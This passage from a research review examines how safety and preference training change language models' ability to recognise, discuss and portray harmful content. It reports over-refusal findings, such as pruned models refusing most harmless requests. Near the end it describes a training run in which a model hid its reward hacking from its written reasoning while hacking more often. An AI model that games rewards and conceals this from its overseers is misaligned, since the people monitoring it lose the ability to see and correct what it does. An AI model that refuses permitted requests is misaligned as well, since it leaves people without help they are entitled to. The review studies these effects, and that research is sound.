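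In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions to label other models' responses as harmful or safe. The instruction-tuned versions generally did better, even when the base models had four worked examples in the prompt. Granite-3.3-8B-instruct correctly labelled 79.4% of responses in BeaverTails, a human-labelled dataset. This counts against the idea that post-training as a whole destroys a model's ability to recognise harmful responses. But instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering yes-or-no questions, which could hide a loss caused by preference training.

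Mistral-7B-instruct was an exception. When it flagged a response, it was right about nine times in ten, but its scores imply that it caught at most about a quarter of the responses it should have flagged on any dataset. These misses shouldn't be attributed to pushing down harmful responses, because Mistral's instruction-tuned models are known for having had little safety training.

*Safe at the Margins* (2025) examines DPO in a model trained to be safer in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Adding DPO after SFT reduced toxic output but sharply increased false positives, in which the model treats harmless content as unsafe. The study suggests that the model had become less able to tell harmless content from unsafe content. But a model can also produce more false positives simply because it has become more cautious. To find out which happened, researchers would need to compare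 the models before and after DPO at the same level of caution, for example with the AUROC.

Alignment may have made one model less likely to recognise race when the wording is ambiguous. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a base model with its aligned version on a word-association task in which an unbiased model would link "black" to negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%, although alignment had reduced openly stated bias. The aligned model appeared to treat "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour, as colours, so nothing made it cautious. When the prompts contained names associated with race, the rate was only 38.5%, so the aligned model could evidently still respond to race when the cue was clear.

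### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested the relationship between production and recognition by damaging one and measuring the other. They first looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers. For each weight $W$, they computed

$$I = W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

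where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes this loss by approximately $-I$. If the weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, then $I$ is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely.

The researchers averaged these scores over 412 harmful answers and selected the weights with the most negative averages. They kept any that also mattered for ordinary instructions and pruned the other selected weights by setting them to zero. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

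The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and another model rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The first four rows come from tests in which the researchers got around refusals where necessary:

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
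| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Labelling prompts refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Explanation prompts refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers but preserved most of the model's ability to label and explain harm. Pruning an equal number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depended on which weights the researchers removed.

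Pruning did impair recognition somewhat, though. The pruned Llama model wrongly labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and the scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a quarter of the scale's range. The models also became more cautious in general. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

The last two rows of the table show that refusals can hide a model's ability to recognise harm. The pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the prompts that only asked whether a request was harmful. A researcher who counted those refusals as wrong answers would conclude that the model had lost this ability. Once Orgad and colleagues got past the refusals, the model labelled 90% of harmful requests correctly.

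A model can also refuse a harmful request without being able to label it correctly. Pruning the weights that Qwen used for labelling made the model call almost every harmful request harmless, but it still refused 81% of those requests when someone made them directly. The same experiment failed in Llama, where pruning could not remove labelling without also damaging the model's general knowledge and fluency.

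Different kinds of harmful output also depended on some of the same weights. Pruning weights identified from answers about malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The underlying knowledge was still there, since retraining on harmful answers largely restored the pruned models' ability to write them, though often with less usable detail. Factual knowledge was much harder to isolate. Pruning the weights most important for trivia questions reduced harmful output as well as factual accuracy.

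### When the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues wanted to know whether this separation comes from safety training, so they repeated the pruning on successive versions of Olmo-3-7B. For each version they looked for the largest reduction in harmful output that cost no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They did this once with the model still able to refuse and, for the later versions, again with refusal disabled:

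| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Reduction, refusal possible | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | – |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | – |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more often. With refusal disabled, pruning could remove only 38.5% of harmful output without too much damage to the model's other abilities. From the DPO stage onwards, it removed more than 94%, so by then harmful output depended on a small set of weights that contributed little to answering trivia questions.

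In the same experiment, with refusal disabled and no pruning, the harmfulness score was 0.60 after SFT and 0.64 after DPO. DPO had left the model able to write harmful answers, though it had made that ability easier to remove.

It is less certain that DPO's pushes on preferred and rejected responses caused the change. Each version has had all the training of the earlier ones, and no comparison model received more SFT instead of DPO. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled experiment would be needed to identify the cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct offers some support for a link with safety training, since pruning removed only 39.7% of its harmful output under the same conditions, but Mistral differs from Olmo in many other ways.

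These experiments also don't show what preference training itself does to recognition. Pruning removes a few weights chosen for their effect on harmful answers, whereas DPO makes small changes throughout the model. The labelling and explanation results come from finished Llama and Qwen models, not from Olmo before and after DPO. Those results show that a model can lose most of its ability to write harmful text while keeping most of its ability to recognise it. This separation may depend on model size, because in Qwen models it was absent at 1.5 billion parameters and clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

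### What the internal states reveal

Probes can avoid the problem of refusals because they do not depend on what the model answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base and post-trained models from several families. In each model, a single direction in the internal states separated true statements from false ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the one found in the base model also worked for influencing the post-trained model. The direction associated with refusal changed much more. Post-training seems to alter how a model responds more than how it represents truth, although the comparison again covers all of post-training, not just preference training.

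A direct test of DPO on toxicity gave a less reassuring result. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a base model without safety training, on pairs of its own replies to toxic comments. A separate classifier chose the less toxic reply as the preferred one. DPO cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. After DPO, probes trained beforehand separated toxic from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.866, which the researchers describe as a substantial drop. New probes trained after DPO did worse, at 0.770.

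The new probes' lower score suggests a shortage of training data. New probes should normally do at least as well as old ones, because they can adapt to any change in the model's internal states. Each original probe learned from 500 replies, and a set of that size would contain about 115 toxic examples before DPO but only about 55 afterwards, when the toxicity rate is 11%. The lower score could also mean that DPO blurred the model's internal distinction between toxic and harmless text, although Lee and colleagues found that the toxic value vectors survive DPO. Wehner and Fritz ran the experiment only once and caution that the results are noisy.

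The replies also differed between the two versions of the model, because the probes were applied to internal states recorded while each version wrote its own replies. DPO may have removed the most blatant insults and left borderline cases that are harder for any classifier to separate. Running both versions on the same fixed set of comments would remove this difference.

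## Can the model still discuss or portray it?

A model can recognize an insult with a one-word label. To quote the insult, explain why it hurts or have a character in a story say it, the model has to write text much like the text that training made less likely. Training against insults is therefore more likely to affect the model's ability to discuss or portray them than its ability to recognize them.

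### How a push on one text reaches others

To a first approximation, a DPO step on one pair changes the log-probability of any other text by

$$C\,\langle g', g^+ - g^-\rangle,$$

where $g'$ is the gradient of that text's log-probability and the other symbols are as before. The text becomes less likely if its gradient has more in common with the rejected response's than with the preferred one's. Suppose the rejected response is an insulting reply to a customer, and the other text is a line spoken by a rude shopkeeper in a novel. If the line's gradient has an inner product of 4 with the insulting reply's and 1 with the polite reply's, its log-probability falls by 3 units. A calm paragraph that quotes the insult might have an inner product of 3 with each, and its probability would then stay the same.

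Two texts tend to have similar gradients when they share tokens and the model is in a similar internal state as it predicts them. A quotation shares nearly all its tokens with the original response, so only the difference in context can keep training from lowering the quotation's probability too. That difference usually prevents only part of the drop, because the hidden embeddings of different responses almost always have a positive inner product, as noted earlier. Some of the decrease in a shared word's probability should therefore carry over even to an unrelated context.

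Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use Ren and Sutherland's analysis to explain over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. "How to kill a Python process" is a typical example. They study only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. After a training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ with target $y$, the log-probabilities of the first token for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

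$$-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ consists of inner products between the gradients of the two prompts' logits and determines how much of the change carries over from the training prompt to the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

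Suppose an answer can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with help, and training adjusts only the output vectors. The change in the log-odds of refusing on another prompt is then the change on the training prompt multiplied by the similarity of their hidden embeddings (1 for the training prompt itself):

| Prompt | Similarity | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt used in training | 1 | 10% | 95% |
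| Close look-alike | 0.8 | 2% | 56% |
| Distant look-alike | 0.5 | 2% | 21% |
| Unrelated question | 0.1 | 2% | 3% |

The table would be the same whether training raised the probability of the refusal or lowered that of the helpful opening, because with only two options, one rises as the other falls. Real training data also contain ordinary questions with helpful answers, which make refusals less likely again.

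### Harmless questions that look harmful

Lu and colleagues trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless look-alikes, and the two refusal rates rose together during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total probability of a list of standard refusals reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. Training hardly changed the measured similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes, which was high from the start.

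The proposed remedy, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), trains the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before ordinary safety training begins. At a middle layer, it pulls together the model's internal states for prompts in the same group and pushes apart the states for prompts in different groups, pushing hardest on those that are most alike. The later layers stay frozen during this step.

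The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of harmless look-alike prompts that the model answered in each of two test sets. Safety is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a separate model judged safe. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's general answers to those of the model with ordinary safety training.

| Method | XSTest | OR-Bench | Safety | Preferred answers |
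|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 66% | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Look-alikes added to the training data | 74% | 53% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Removing a refusal direction afterwards | 93% | 71% | 93% | 35.7% |
| DCR | 93% | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |

The OR-Bench result is more informative than the XSTest result, because DCR's contrastive stage used the same 250 XSTest prompts that appear in the test. On OR-Bench, DCR also raised the share of answered prompts from 59% to 85% in Llama-3-8B and from 72% to 83% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. General answers from the two larger models became slightly worse, losing slightly more comparisons than they won.

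This supports the explanation of why refusals spread, since they spread less after DCR reduced the similarity between the two groups. But other explanations could also fit. The contrastive stage also teaches the model to tell the groups apart, which might help for other reasons, and removing a refusal direction from the finished model worked equally well on both sets of look-alikes.

The experiment also used only SFT, with no rejected responses, so over-refusal can arise without training that directly pushes responses down. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about much larger models. They applied SFT alone to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, then compared them with the production models. The rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers were similar, so the later stages of training had apparently changed them little.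 The team does not extend this finding to other model families. The increase in false positives after DPO in the model trained for Singlish suggests that preference training can still make over-refusal worse.

### Playing villains

Fiction is a harder test of portrayal, because a convincing villain has to say things that an assistant should not. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test set of 800 characters, mostly from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and a scene, and had it continue the scene. Other language models then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

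$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ the highest single rating and $T$ the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two errors, rated 3 and 2, in ten turns scores 3.7. These are the averages over all the models tested:

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
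| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the decline, 0.43 points, comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 below egoists. The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or described the task as playing a role, and letting models reason first did not help. But the difference is small in practice, since the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains corresponds to about one extra minor error per character.

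Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they did not vary that training, for example by testing the same model before and after alignment. The decline could instead reflect the difficulty of the roles. A scheming character has to appear friendly while intending harm, which is hard to write and to grade, and a judge could easily mark feigned kindness as out of character. The judges were also language models, so they may share the weaknesses they were grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro both assigned the moral levels and took part in the test.

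The scores of individual models do not clearly follow the strength of their safety training. The drop from flawed characters to egoists ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Yi and colleagues point out that the Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, rank low at playing villains but high as general chatbots. But Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) played villains worse than any Claude model (2.48 to 2.56), and the study did not independently measure how much safety training each model received.

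The results for particular traits also give mixed support to the safety explanation. In its favour, characters with negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for those with positive traits, and hypocritical and deceitful villains were among the hardest to play. But loyal villains had a higher penalty (3.74) than cruel (3.33) or manipulative ones (3.39), though there were only 23 loyal villains. Loyalty also had the highest penalty of the common traits among moral paragons, whose portrayal doesn't conflict with safety training.

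In a scene between two cunning rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced their manoeuvring with insults, shouting and threats. If safety training had suppressed hostile language in general, we would expect villains to be too mild. Yi and colleagues suggest that training penalises deceit more heavily than aggression, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that open anger is easier to write than manipulation. The models did well with some violent characters, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose average penalty was only 1.29.

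### What base models predict better

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on a related ability, predicting what real people do and write. The main test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games (in which two players choose between two moves over several rounds). For each decision, the models received the history of the game and assigned a probability to each choice, such as "accept" or "reject". In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human choices won.

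| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Matrix games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in bargaining, the aligned models were ahead in the first round, by 61 wins to 32, and then lost by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that once a game has a history, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, which raters would not approve of in an assistant. In a single round, people stay closer to the textbook solution, and so do aligned models.

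This is better evidence than the role-play scores because it compares related models directly. The reversal also rules out a general decline in ability. It does not fully show that aligned models still know about retaliation and merely express it less, because success with lotteries is weak evidence of that. Simple instructions did not bring the knowledge out. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. Base models may also be better at continuing the pattern in a long transcript, which would give the same result even if training had not suppressed selfish behaviour. Most of the aligned models had been through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

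Aligned models are also worse at predicting human writing. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and chat data. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. This is nearly unavoidable on web text, because a base model already predicts such text about as well as it can, and by the earlier argument about averages, almost any change to its probabilities makes the predictions worse. More surprisingly, the gap remained on chat data, and it persisted after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text in question.

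That result suggests a lasting change, but not one aimed at particular content. When reading human text, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability (above $10^{-8}$) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. They became narrow only when continuing their own text, where the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. So human phrasing still had some probability, but the models moved away from it once they started writing. In fiction, a model might likewise give a villain's line a reasonable probability when reading it, but return to its usual style when writing the next one.

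### Facts a model avoids stating

Political censorship can be used to test whether a model can still discuss a subject, because the right answers are known. Models from Chinese companies often refuse to answer questions about sensitive events, leave out key facts or make false claims. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models on 90 questions about such events.

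The models sometimes gave the true facts, so they had not lost the knowledge. They could also classify their own false answers accurately, almost as well as an uncensored model. A model can therefore avoid stating a fact in conversation and still use it to judge a statement.

The avoidance can vary within a single subject. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of true and false statements about 31 politically sensitive facts. One neutrally worded item is that the Chinese government used military force against protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and an 8-billion-parameter model gave the true statement a log-probability 17.96 higher. A more provocative item is that China censors discussion of the massacre, and the same model gave a false statement a log-probability 17.56 higher, making it about 42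 million times as likely as the true one. The length and wording of the statements also affect these margins, so two items are not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from training. Developers could also have produced the censorship through SFT or the choice of pre-training data, without pushing any true answer down.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small run in which training reduced a model's descriptions of its own reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is a problem of reinforcement learning, so the result does not come from training on preference pairs, and the run was not part of any production model.

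Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

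The 61% drop is in how often certain words appeared, and the number of openly acknowledged hacks probably fell much less. If hacks became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The word count may have fallen further because the model mentioned hacking more briefly, or in words that the count did not cover.

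Here training could act directly on descriptions of the behaviour, and they became rarer while the behaviour itself became more common. This differs from the spreading described at the start, where training against a behaviour also pushes down descriptions of it.
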